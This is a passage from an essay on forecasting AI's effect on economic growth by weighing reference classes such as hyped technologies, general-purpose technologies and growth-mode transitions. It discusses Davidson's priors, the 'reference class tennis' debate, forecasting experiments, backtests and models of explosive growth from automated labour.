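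Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter version of the work, gives the reasons for these numbers. A well-funded field was trying to build AGI, and science had a record of impressive successes, but developments as big as AGI were very rare. The 8% is a compromise between these considerations.

Davidson's forecast is now mostly of historical interest. He thought the AI of 2020 might be too weak for AGI to arrive within five years, and calculated that if there was none by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. No system met his definition by the end of 2025. But spending grew faster than in his cautious scenario, where the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. AI has also become far more capable, which the isolated person he imagined would not know.

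Davidson's simplest calculation, updated with N at 300, 70 failed years and 24 years to go, gives a 24/393, or 6%, chance of AGI by 2050. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts the figure from his full mixture at about 11%.

People who did look at the details of AI reached higher numbers even then. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the organisation Davidson worked for, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The last figure is more than three times Davidson's 20%, though the two were forecasting slightly different things. Davidson later built a detailed model of AI development in which AGI arrives around 2040. He had always meant the 8% as a starting point that forecasters would adjust using what they knew about AI.

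### Mixing the classes

A forecaster who can't decide between the three classes can use all of them, by giving each a class weight. The chance of each band is then an average:

chance of a band = hype weight × its chance for hyped technologies + general-purpose weight × its chance for general-purpose technologies + growth-mode weight × its chance for growth-mode transitions

The weights must add up to 100%, so the classes can't overlap here. "General-purpose" therefore means a general-purpose technology that does not start a faster growth mode. If AI does start one, band C follows by definition, and we assume for simplicity that this happens by 2050.

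Suppose the weights are 30% for hype, 60% for general-purpose and 10% for growth mode:

- Band A: 0.3 × 90% + 0.6 × 45% = 54%
- Band B: 0.3 × 10% + 0.6 × 55% = 36%
- Band C: 10%

These weights are only an illustration, although 10% is close to what we get by counting doublings of output. Band A has slightly more than half of the probability, so the median forecast is near the top of that band. In that forecast, AI adds a little under 0.3 points to yearly productivity growth, and the world economy grows by a little under 3% a year instead of 2.5%, a difference most people would barely notice.

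The average looks nothing like the median. Let AI add 0.15 points to yearly output growth in band A, 1 point in band B and 27.5 points in band C, which is the difference between 2.5% growth and the 30% at which band C begins. The expected addition is:

0.54 × 0.15 + 0.36 × 1 + 0.10 × 27.5 = 3.2 points a year

Band C has a tenth of the weight but contributes 2.75 of the 3.2 points of expected extra growth, or 86%. The average implies that the economy will grow by 5.7% a year, which falls in the gap between bands B and C.

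The next table changes only the weights. Its last two rows set the growth-mode weight to the lowest and highest chances from the counting exercise, and split the rest between hype and general-purpose roughly one to two, as before.

| Weights: hype / general-purpose / growth mode | Band A | Band B | Band C | Expected extra growth per year | Share from growth mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 60 / 10 | 54% | 36% | 10% | 3.2 points | 86% |
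| 70 / 20 / 10 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 3.0 points | 91% |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3.3 points | 84% |
| 33 / 66.5 / 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.6 points | 22% |
| 28 / 55 / 17 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 5.1 points | 92% |

Moving weight between hype and general-purpose changes the median, which is well inside band A in the second row and inside band B in the third. Expected growth barely changes, staying between 3.0 and 3.3 points. So the public argument over whether AI is a bubble or the new electricity matters much more for the most likely outcome than for the average one.

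By contrast, raising the growth-mode weight from 0.5% to 17% leaves the median close to the border between bands A and B but increases the expected extra growth from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The growth mode accounts for half of the expected extra growth at a weight of about 1.8%, and few people could say confidently whether their own weight should be 1% or 3%.

There is a case for ignoring the average altogether, because it depends on the growth rate in band C, which nobody knows. The 30% figure is only the bottom of the band, and with Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks, the growth mode would dominate the average at almost any weight. A pension fund planning for the likeliest future can reasonably use the median. But a government that wants to be ready for a very fast change can't, because the median is almost the same whether the chance of that change is one in 200 or one in six.

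Two forecasters could therefore accept every historical figure in these tables and still differ eightfold on how much growth to expect from AI. Past cases give reasonable estimates of what happens within each class, at least for hyped and general-purpose technologies, but the forecast depends mostly on how much weight each class gets, which past cases don't settle.

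## Rules for choosing a class, and whether they settle the matter

The forecast depends mostly on the weight each class gets, so a good general rule for choosing a class would settle much of the argument about AI and growth. Philosophers have looked for one since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have run experiments on how people pick comparisons, and forecasters who disagree about AI have accused each other of picking whichever class gives the answer they want.

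### Reference class tennis

In January 2010, a blogger called taw complained on LessWrong that many of its readers believed things that the record of similar cases ruled out. One was the "singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself and rapidly transform the world. taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%.

Hanson had already picked another class. In June 2008 he counted four times when growth had sped up with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he predicted that output in the next era would double every week or two. He also predicted that people would find excuses to treat the next transition as an exception, as dot-com investors had done.

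The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected to both. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he called the problem "reference class tennis" and offered a class of his own. Self-improving AI, he argued, could be grouped with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and those two cases suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Whatever AI does, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that it resembled his class.

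taw's figure is the easiest to check. Even a hundred failed prophecies wouldn't justify a probability of zero, since adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. Other readers objected that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. taw could answer that the class contains beliefs, and hardly anyone believed in the Industrial Revolution beforehand. But then the class tells us only about prophets. They have nearly always been wrong, and farming and industry transformed the world anyway. taw's class is a good reason to give little weight to somebody's confidence that AI will change everything, but it is hardly a reason to think that it won't.

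Yudkowsky bases his own rule on the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished. In another, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

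A student's next essay differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other, and much the same things delay it each time. Yudkowsky argues that only cases like this justify forecasting from past cases and then ignoring further arguments. He thinks farming and industry are too different from self-improving AI to qualify, however well the method predicts when essays will be finished.

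Hanson replied in the comments that the projection was only part of his case, and that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He also denied that the two views were sharply distinct. He said that every forecast relies on abstractions, and that what matters is how well grounded they are. In his account, an outside view uses features that are easy to see and widely known to be useful, while an inside view uses hidden features and longer chains of inference. He wanted to see the track record of people who had reasoned with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving." Yudkowsky answered that it would be better to list the past events without labels and ask how much we can learn from them about AI. He thought the inference from farming to AI would then look weak.

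Hanson is right that Yudkowsky's alternative needs a track record as much as Hanson's own method does. But his reply doesn't justify forecasting doubling times from three or four very different events, because how easily people can see a feature has no bearing on whether it makes economies grow.

Yudkowsky himself had set out the other side's best answer in his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain*. Its Plato argues that death must lead back to life, just as sleep leads back to waking. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight the next day, and says that having many rival classes suggests the method won't work well. Plato replies that a poor estimate can still be the best one available. Someone who had only seen people sleep would do best to guess that a cat sleeps eight hours too. Cats sleep much longer, but nobody could have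 learned that from watching people. Most people who forecast AI's effect from history rely on some version of this reply.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The best-known philosophical rule, from the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the 60-year-old smoker, this means using the figures for smokers of his age and sex, without narrowing the class until it contains only him.

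The rule works less well for the family building its own house in Georgia. If the survey gave an average for owner-built houses in the South Atlantic states, the family should use it. Otherwise, the family has one figure for owner-built houses and another for South Atlantic houses. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower in Reichenbach's sense. Later philosophers have stated more exactly that a figure for a narrower class overrides the figure for a broader class that contains it. This does not settle which figure to use when two classes only overlap.

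AI's classes overlap in the same way. The narrowest useful class might be technologies that were both heavily hyped and general-purpose, such as railways, electricity and the internet. That class has only a handful of cases, and a forecaster has to decide how many are enough. Suppose six of Goldfarb and Kirsch's 58 innovations reached band B. If we treat the 58 as a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. For general-purpose technologies, where two of the three measured cases reached band B, the same calculation gives a range from 9% to 99%, which Reichenbach probably would not have called reliable.

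Growth-mode transitions fail his test because there have been only two, too few for reliable statistics. Someone who applied the rule strictly would drop the class and so give a transition no weight. This is a mistake, because a lack of statistics about rare events isn't evidence that they won't happen again.

Hájek argues that nobody can escape the reference class problem by redefining "probability". Someone who defines it as the share of equally possible cases must decide how to divide up the cases. Someone who defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result must decide which features belong to the set-up. Someone who defines it as a degree of belief must say what the belief should match. If it should match a frequency, they must again choose which frequency. If it needn't match anything, it's hard to see why anyone should act on it.

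Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The smoker has one chance of dying within ten years given that he is a 60-year-old man, another given that he also smokes, and so on. None of these is his single true chance, and they don't contradict each other. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the man which one to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) also concludes that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should limit what we believe, rather than choosing an interpretation of probability.

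Likewise, we can say that AI has about a 55% chance of reaching band B by 2050 if it is an ordinary general-purpose technology, and about a 10% chance if it is just another hyped one. Both statements can be true, but a forecaster still needs to decide how much weight to give each condition.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with what happened to smokers, to people in Georgia and to smokers in Georgia, and then correct them. Forecasters can't correct their predictions of AI's impact this way, because AI will arrive only once.

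### Experiments on choosing comparisons

People often stop looking as soon as they find a comparison that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials compared the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

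In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story and test a way to avoid the mistake. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water. They hid the identity of conflicts that had already ended and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts just picked an outcome. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which outcome it implied. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, so the experts did not have to weigh the evidence themselves.

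Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts who simply picked an outcome were right 32% of the time, and those who used the structured method were right 46% of the time. The structured method did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the nurses' dispute. In the water dispute it was right 92% of the time, against 50% for unaided experts, but for the takeover both groups did far worse than chance. When experts could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, the structured method was right 60% of the time. Discussing the problem with other people didn't help.

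This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and the difference would arise by chance about one time in 25. They also counted as unaided 44 forecasts from experts who were asked for similar cases but couldn't think of any. In related tests, Green did better by having people act out the conflicts without any comparisons, which gave the right answer 62% of the time. For a dispute between a few parties, imagining the case in detail may work better than looking for similar ones.

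In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that forming a reference class worked better in a study of private-equity investment decisions than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a second study, of film revenues, a method that combined a reference class with attention to how similar each case was to the film in question beat standard regression models.

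McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise with a private-equity group. The group first forecast an investment's return step by step, and its median forecast was about 50%. It then compared the deal with others of its kind and found that the forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article also reports a conversation with the head of a major film studio, who typically forecast a new film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two.

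Debates about AI often rely on electricity as the single comparison, because economists know the story of the factory and its drive shaft well and it's easy to remember. Steam is an older and equally respectable comparison, but its yearly gain was only about a quarter as large and took longer to arrive. Anyone who uses electricity alone forecasts from the larger gain without having to defend the choice.

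McKinsey Quarterly argues that forecasters can find a reference class even for ground-breaking inventions. Its example is the music company EMI, which tried to sell its new medical scanner in the 1970s and lost to competitors that already had sales networks. Many companies have entered an industry without a sales network, so EMI could have learned from them even though its scanner was new. Similarly, someone asking whether an AI company will repay its investors can look at plenty of earlier companies, but there may not be many cases for judging what AI will do to world output.

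Language models can help find comparisons, but their mistakes are the opposite of people's. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* gave 199 people and eight models business problems along with past cases that might or might not apply. People often overlooked a case that fitted but rarely used one that didn't. The models found the right cases but often offered wrong ones too. A forecaster who asks a model what AI resembles will probably get a long list and need to remove the comparisons that don't fit.

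Before his team ran the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' political forecasts between 1987 and 2003. According to Kokotajlo, every group of experts did worse than simple statistical rules, including rules that just extended recent trends. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting it using the details. But political events become much harder to predict beyond about two years, so his results offer little guidance on how far to adjust a forecast for 2050.

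For AI, these experiments support writing down many past cases before judging any of them, rating how similar each one is to AI, and using a rule fixed in advance to turn the ratings into a forecast. They don't show what ratings experts should give, so one expert might rate electricity 9 and farming 2, while another might do the reverse.

### Methods that go by the same name

In 2019 Kokotajlo urged forecasters to use the outside view far more than comes naturally, but in 2021 he wanted them to stop using the term. By then, he wrote, people used it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive among both the things people call outside views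 and the things they call inside views.

Kokotajlo did not object to any of these methods, but the experimental evidence supports reference classes, and he thought people trusted the other methods because they associated them with reference classes. He asked people to say which method they were using. Someone replied that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough, since there are always several.

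The advice is easy to apply to forecasts of AI and growth. Roodman extends a trend. Critics who discount predictions by people with AI to sell are correcting for a bias. Someone who rejects a doubling time of a few weeks because it sounds absurd is reacting to its strangeness. Hanson's forecast that AI will spread slowly comes closer to reference class forecasting, but by Yudkowsky's standard it counts as analogy if AI differs from steam and electricity more than those two differ from each other. All of these methods have some value, but the success of comparison classes in a tournament is weak evidence for most of them.

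### Five tests for the three classes

The rules and experiments suggest five questions to ask about a reference class before trusting it. The table gives rough answers to them for each of AI's three classes.

| Test | Hyped technology | General-purpose technology | Growth-mode transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI differ from the members no more than they differ from each other? | Yes, because they vary so much | Perhaps | Two members are too few to tell |
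| Can people recognise a member early on? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Are there enough cases? | 58 | 3 with measured gains | 2 |
| Did someone define the class before knowing its answer? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Would it have worked in the past? | For investors in 1995, but not for output in 1900 | Somewhat in 1900 and 1995 | Only over a century or more |

The similarity test favours loose classes. Goldfarb and Kirsch's 58 innovations include nylon hosiery, antibiotics and the telephone, and AI differs from these little more than they differ from one another. But the average of such a varied class is a poor guide to any one member. AI's similarity to earlier general-purpose technologies depends on whether it can do the work that people moved into after those technologies replaced their old jobs. If it can, it differs from steam, electricity and computers in a way that they don't differ from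 each other.

Only the growth-mode class clearly fails the test of early recognition, since a transition shows itself only once growth has sped up.

Asking when someone defined a class guards against Yudkowsky's main worry, that people settle on a conclusion and then search for a class that supports it. Medical researchers guard against a similar problem by publishing their plan for analysing a trial before they see the results. taw's class fails the test because it appeared in the middle of an argument, and so does Yudkowsky's own, which he offered partly to make fun of the game. Goldfarb and Kirsch do well because they took their main sample from other people's lists and published it in 2019, before the present boom. They weren't fully protected, though, because Goldfarb was already sure that year that a bubble was forming.

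Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies in 1995, long before anyone used the term to forecast the effect of language models. But they already knew how steam and electricity had turned out, so the definition describes past successes. David's explanation of delayed productivity gains is more impressive, because he published it in 1990, a few years before the gains from computers appeared. Hanson published his eras in 1998, also well before the present boom, but he knew when farming and industry had arrived and chose the number of eras to fit.

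### What the classes would have predicted in 1780, 1900 and 1995

Backtesting a method means working out what it would have predicted at some point in the past. A commenter on taw's post suggested collecting old long-range forecasts about technology and checking how they turned out. Without such a collection, we can imagine a forecaster at three dates, looking thirty years ahead each time.

In 1780, James Watt's steam engines had been on sale for only four years. Someone who then classed steam as a hyped technology, or as a useful one that would spread slowly, would have expected little economic effect by 1810 and been right. Steam had no clear effect on British productivity until after 1830.

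Over a century the same forecast would have failed badly. According to Hanson's figures, as Yudkowsky quotes them, output doubled every 860 years in the farming era and every 58 years from about 1730. Output would have grown by 8% in a hundred years at the farming rate, but it more than tripled at the new one. Only the growth-mode class allowed for that much growth. In 1780, however, farming was the only such transition anyone could have studied, and Hanson's method would have dated the next one more than a thousand years too late. A forecaster using the class could have seen that an enormous change was possible, but not that it would involve steam or come in the nineteenth century.

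In 1900, Edison's first power station was 18 years old and London's bubble in electric lighting shares had long since burst. Someone who compared electricity with other hyped technologies would have expected almost no effect on national productivity by 1930. Someone who compared it with steam would have expected labour productivity growth to rise by around 0.35 percentage points a year, starting after about 1935. The surge that David explains with his account of the electric factory came in the United States in the 1920s. Aghion and Bunel's figures show one in Europe too, where labour productivity growth was 1.3 points a year higher from 1921 to 1932 than before the First World War. The person who chose steam would have been right to expect a real gain after a long delay, but the gain was almost four times as large and came more than ten years sooner. Electricity did not bring an acceleration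 like the one that farming or industry brought.

In 1995, the hype class would have prepared investors in internet companies for the dot-com crash but misled economists, because American productivity growth began to rise almost at once. The general-purpose class would have correctly predicted a gain, but the predicted date depended on the starting point. Assuming computers would take as long as electricity, a forecaster counting from the microprocessor in 1971 would have expected the gains around 2011, after the boom had ended, while one counting from the first electronic computers would have expected them in the 1980s.

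Tetlock's tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score, which we can use here. For each possible outcome, the score takes the difference between the probability the forecaster gave it and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then squares that difference. The squares are added up, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives 90% to band A and 10% to band B scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if band A happens, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if band B does.

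The table scores three forecasters on their predictions for the thirty years after each date. The first always gives today's estimate for hyped technologies. The second uses only the general-purpose technologies whose results were known by that date, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure as before. It gives band B a 50% chance in 1780, 33% in 1900 and 50% in 1995. The third uses no history and always gives bands A and B a 50% chance each.

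| Forecaster | 1780, band A happened | 1900, band B happened | 1995, band B happened | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyped technology | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.09 |
| General-purpose technology | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Even split between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The general-purpose class does much better than the hype class but worse than the forecaster who knew nothing. The table omits the growth-mode class because it doesn't help in choosing between A and B.

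The ranking is also fragile. The 1995 result is based on attributing to the internet a boom that owed a lot to computers more generally. If the internet alone added less than 0.3 points a year, the outcome was band A, the hype class's average score improves to 0.55, and it beats the general-purpose class. The three test cases are also all successes, chosen because they are famous. A fairer backtest would include failures, such as the nuclear-powered economy that people expected in the 1950s. Each failure would score only 0.02 for the hype class and 0.50 for the even split, so adding four would be enough to put the hype class ahead of the even split.

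So neither the backtest nor the other tests settle which class to use. The hype class does best on the tests that concern data, but those tests don't show that its average applies to AI. The growth-mode class does worst on nearly all of them. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure from it, but not to give it zero weight, because a class with two members would also have failed these tests in 1780, early in the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster still has to judge how much each test matters, as Davidson had to judge how informative each of his four classes was.

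### The case for refusing to forecast

Perhaps the right response is to give no number. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A car insurer can learn from thousands of similar drivers. Someone forecasting a war has fewer past cases, and those cases are less alike. For extinction by AI, they argued, no class is close enough, and the analyst has to choose one by intuition. They also thought that a government should be able to justify its policies with reasons its citizens can assess, and that a guess presented as a percentage is not such a reason.

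Their target was extinction, but much of the argument also applies to explosive growth. Estimates of the chance of a growth-mode transition by 2050 ranged from 0.5% to 17%, depending entirely on what was counted. Tetlock also gives them some support. He advises forecasters not to waste time on questions where even sophisticated models do no better than chance, and growth thirty years from now may be one of them.

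The usual reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a plan for supporting people during explosive growth would cost $1 billion now and save $20 billion if the growth came. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of that growth is above 5%. A government that rejects the plan is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official writes down a figure, and leaving the figure unstated makes it harder to challenge.

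Precision also helped the best Good Judgment Project forecasters. Kokotajlo reports that they became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities, though he was later told that this took coarser rounding than he first thought. The project's forecasters answered questions that resolved within a year and learned from their scores. Nobody forecasting growth in 2050 will get such feedback in time to use it.

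I think the reply works against a complete refusal, but it doesn't show that the number will be any good. In the example, the range from 0.5% to 17% includes the 5% threshold, so the historical record doesn't settle whether to pay for the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather look for policies that are worth having whichever forecast is right, and they put particular weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Better unemployment insurance, for example, would help in a bust, a slow change or a very fast one. This approach works well where such policies exist, but it is less help to an electricity company deciding whether to build power stations for data centres, because the company has to bet on one level of demand.

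Yudkowsky proposed arguing about causes instead. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon points out that people who find different classes self-evident have no way to settle their disagreement, but could look for evidence if they disagreed about how something works inside. Plato replies that they may only agree on something foolish, and Yudkowsky admits that such reasoning usually supports only weak and vague predictions. Even so, a weak prediction about whether machines can replace human workers, including researchers, might shift the class weights more than any of the five tests would.

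## Whether AI can replace human labour, research included

A forecaster can choose a reference class for AI by asking what made economies grow faster in the past and whether AI has that feature, instead of judging how closely it resembles electricity overall. Doctors likewise compare a 60-year-old smoker with other smokers rather than with other people born on a Tuesday, because smoking causes early deaths.

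The choice of reference class can rule out an answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek complain that the usual projections from reference classes leave no room for AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Someone who groups AI with broadband will forecast an effect about as big as broadband's, whatever AI turns out to be able to do.

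Garfinkel (*The impact of artificial intelligence*, 2023) thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer, and that such technologies change economies, armies and politics gradually. But he thinks AI would be a "revolutionary" technology if it ended up replacing human labour in most domains, and the closest parallels would then be the arrival of farming and of industry.

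Forecasters can use this feature earlier than the growth-mode class, which nobody can apply until growth has already sped up. People can see that a machine does a job long before the effect reaches national statistics. But neither farming nor industry replaced human labour in most domains, so AI would be the only member of a class defined this way. A forecaster still needs a reason to think that replacing labour would speed up growth as much as farming and industry did.

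### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

The economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto sort inventions by how long they raise growth. In their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues give an example of each kind:

- The light bulb let people see better at work and have fewer accidents. Once every workplace had one, output per hour stayed higher but stopped rising faster than before.
- The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to other inventions, including the rearranged factory. Each new invention gave growth another push.
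- The microscope made research itself more productive. They call this an invention in the method of invention.

Suppose an invention raises output per hour by 5% and takes 20 years to spread. If it is like the light bulb and leads to no further inventions, it adds about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth for 20 years and then nothing. If it is like the dynamo and leads to another invention of the same size every ten years, two are always spreading at once, and growth stays about 0.5 points higher for as long as the inventions keep coming. An invention like the microscope makes inventions of all kinds arrive faster. If Crafts is right that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly as a new way of inventing, this third type is also the link between a general-purpose technology and a new growth mode.

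Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. AI can sharpen images from an imperfect telescope, search large bodies of text for patterns and draft grant applications. Researchers can also use it to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a patient or a material, and so do more with fewer laboratories.

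Their evidence that AI already helps research is thin. AI-related patents in the United States rose by about half after 2018, but the whole rise had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors. Programmers and scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of jobs. This shows that researchers are interested in AI and use it, but not that they discover more.

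Baily and colleagues acknowledge several doubts. A scientist who has to check and edit AI's drafts may save no time. Researchers disagree about whether language models learn how the world works or only collect rules of thumb, and models that only collect rules of thumb would be poor at finding scientific laws. Earlier kinds of AI also raised productivity, and if their effect is fading, generative AI must make up the loss just to keep productivity growth at its current rate. In their June paper, *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect a lasting gain, but only after a long wait.

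### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes AI's potential to take over tasks in ordinary production from its potential to change how people come up with new ideas. Each possibility creates a feedback loop.

Today an economy can use its output to buy more laptops but not more workers. If it keeps buying laptops, it eventually runs out of people to use them. But suppose machines did all the work, including building more machines. Then:

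growth of the machine workforce = share of output invested × yearly output per machine ÷ cost of a machine − share that wears out each year

Suppose machines have replaced every worker, each produces $60,000 a year, and 10% wear out annually. The economy invests 25% of its output in new machines. If a machine costs $50,000, the workforce and output both grow by 20% a year. At $37,500 growth is 30%, the bottom of band C. At $150,000 the investment only replaces the machines that wear out, and the economy doesn't grow. So replacing every worker would not guarantee fast growth, because the machines also have to be cheap.

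The second loop starts when machines also do research. Their discoveries raise output per machine or make machines cheaper, so growth speeds up. If research doubled the yearly output of the $50,000 machine, growth would rise from 20% to 50%.

New ideas are getting harder to find, which weakens this loop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a US estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. That is still enough for growth to accelerate. Twice as many machines could produce twice as much with the same ideas, because any number of factories can use one design. With the 25% gain from new ideas, output would be two and a half times as large. Land or raw materials might run short, but growth would still accelerate as long as doubling the machines alone raised output by more than about 60%.

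They also estimated what an AI worker might cost. A common guess is that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and hardware that fast cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, their simplest model, which assumes no new ideas, has the American economy growing by 30% a year if it invested at least 20% of its output.

That result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If the true figure were ten times higher, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the country would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips could close the gap. According to Baily and colleagues' figures for graphics chips, the price of computing fell by more than 20% a year between 2007 and 2024, and at that rate a tenfold difference would disappear in about ten years. But robots would add to the cost, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary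 of the same work, notes that nobody knows by how much.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy uses the second loop to explain past growth as well as possible future growth. In Roodman's model, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson argues that this loop stopped working around 1880, because people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown by a fairly steady 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, since extra output would pay for extra AI systems.

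If Davidson is right, the best comparison for such an AI is the whole period before 1880, when the workforce grew along with output. He expects critics to say he is claiming that this time is different, and replies that in one sense he is claiming it will be the same.

Some evidence supports his account of the past. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BC matched their ranking by technology in 1500, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and most research on very long-run growth describes a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady acceleration. Even if the loop operated before 1880, the economy took centuries to double for most of that time. The forecast of explosive growth depends on building machines much faster than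 people can raise children, and the historical record can't show how much faster that would be.

### The tasks that are left

Both loops assume that machines do everything. Suppose instead that every product needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions, with the same number of people on each, and that AI takes over 90 of the tasks, free and without limit. All the workers move to the other ten tasks, so each has ten times as many people and output rises tenfold. Output then stops rising, because the number of people limits it again.

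A tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year, which falls between bands B and C. The table gives the growth from automation alone for other shares and speeds.

| Tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Growth per year over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 75% | 4 | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 26% | 12% |

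Automating 90% of tasks would bring explosive growth only if it happened in under nine years, and automating 75% only if it happened within little more than five. This fits Epoch AI's judgment that growth could surge briefly even if people still did some tasks, but that leaving 25% of tasks to people could plausibly prevent the surge. Any surge would end once automation stopped. Davidson cites a model by Aghion and others in which growth stays high only if new tasks keep being automated.

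The arithmetic assumes that people use what humans make and what machines make in fixed proportions. This is pessimistic, because in practice people often switch to whatever becomes cheap. But it is optimistic to treat machines as free and unlimited, since AI needs chips and electricity, and laws may keep it out of some jobs.

Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the obstacles of regulation, the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend, and the chance that automation takes a century or more. They worry less about natural resources. They estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land.

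Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, though he says he has spent very little time on the question. He points out that large economies have grown by 10% a year and that some companies grow by 30%. Neither is strong evidence for the world as a whole, which can't catch up by copying existing technology, as those economies did, or hire people and buy machines from outside, as a company can.

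### The odds of explosive growth

In the argument from cause, the weight of the growth-mode class depends on the probability that AI will be able to replace most human labour, and the probability that explosive growth will follow if it can. Forecasters have estimated one or both of these probabilities.

| Forecaster | What the odds cover | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI that can replace labour arrives in time for explosive growth this century | Over 30% |
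| Davidson | Explosive growth, if such AI arrives | Over a third |
| Davidson | Both | Over 10% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by 2100 | About 50% |
| Besiroglu, in a debate | Explosive growth, if AI spreads throughout the economy | 65% |
| Matt Clancy, in the same debate | Explosive growth, if AI spreads throughout the economy | 10% to 20% |

Davidson's 10% is a minimum, and an appendix to his report gives about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu meant their 50% to include the chance that AI able to replace labour arrives at all, though people often quote it as the chance of explosive growth once such AI exists. In the debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, growth of 20% a year seems to have counted as explosive.

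These odds mostly run to 2100, so they are too high for 2050. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace most human labour early enough to affect growth by 2050. The chance of explosive growth is then 26% with Besiroglu's 65%, and 4% with Clancy's lower figure. This gap is smaller than the one between counting past transitions by the year and by progress, but it is still large, and it comes entirely from disagreement about how the economy would respond to very capable AI.

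### What economists expect

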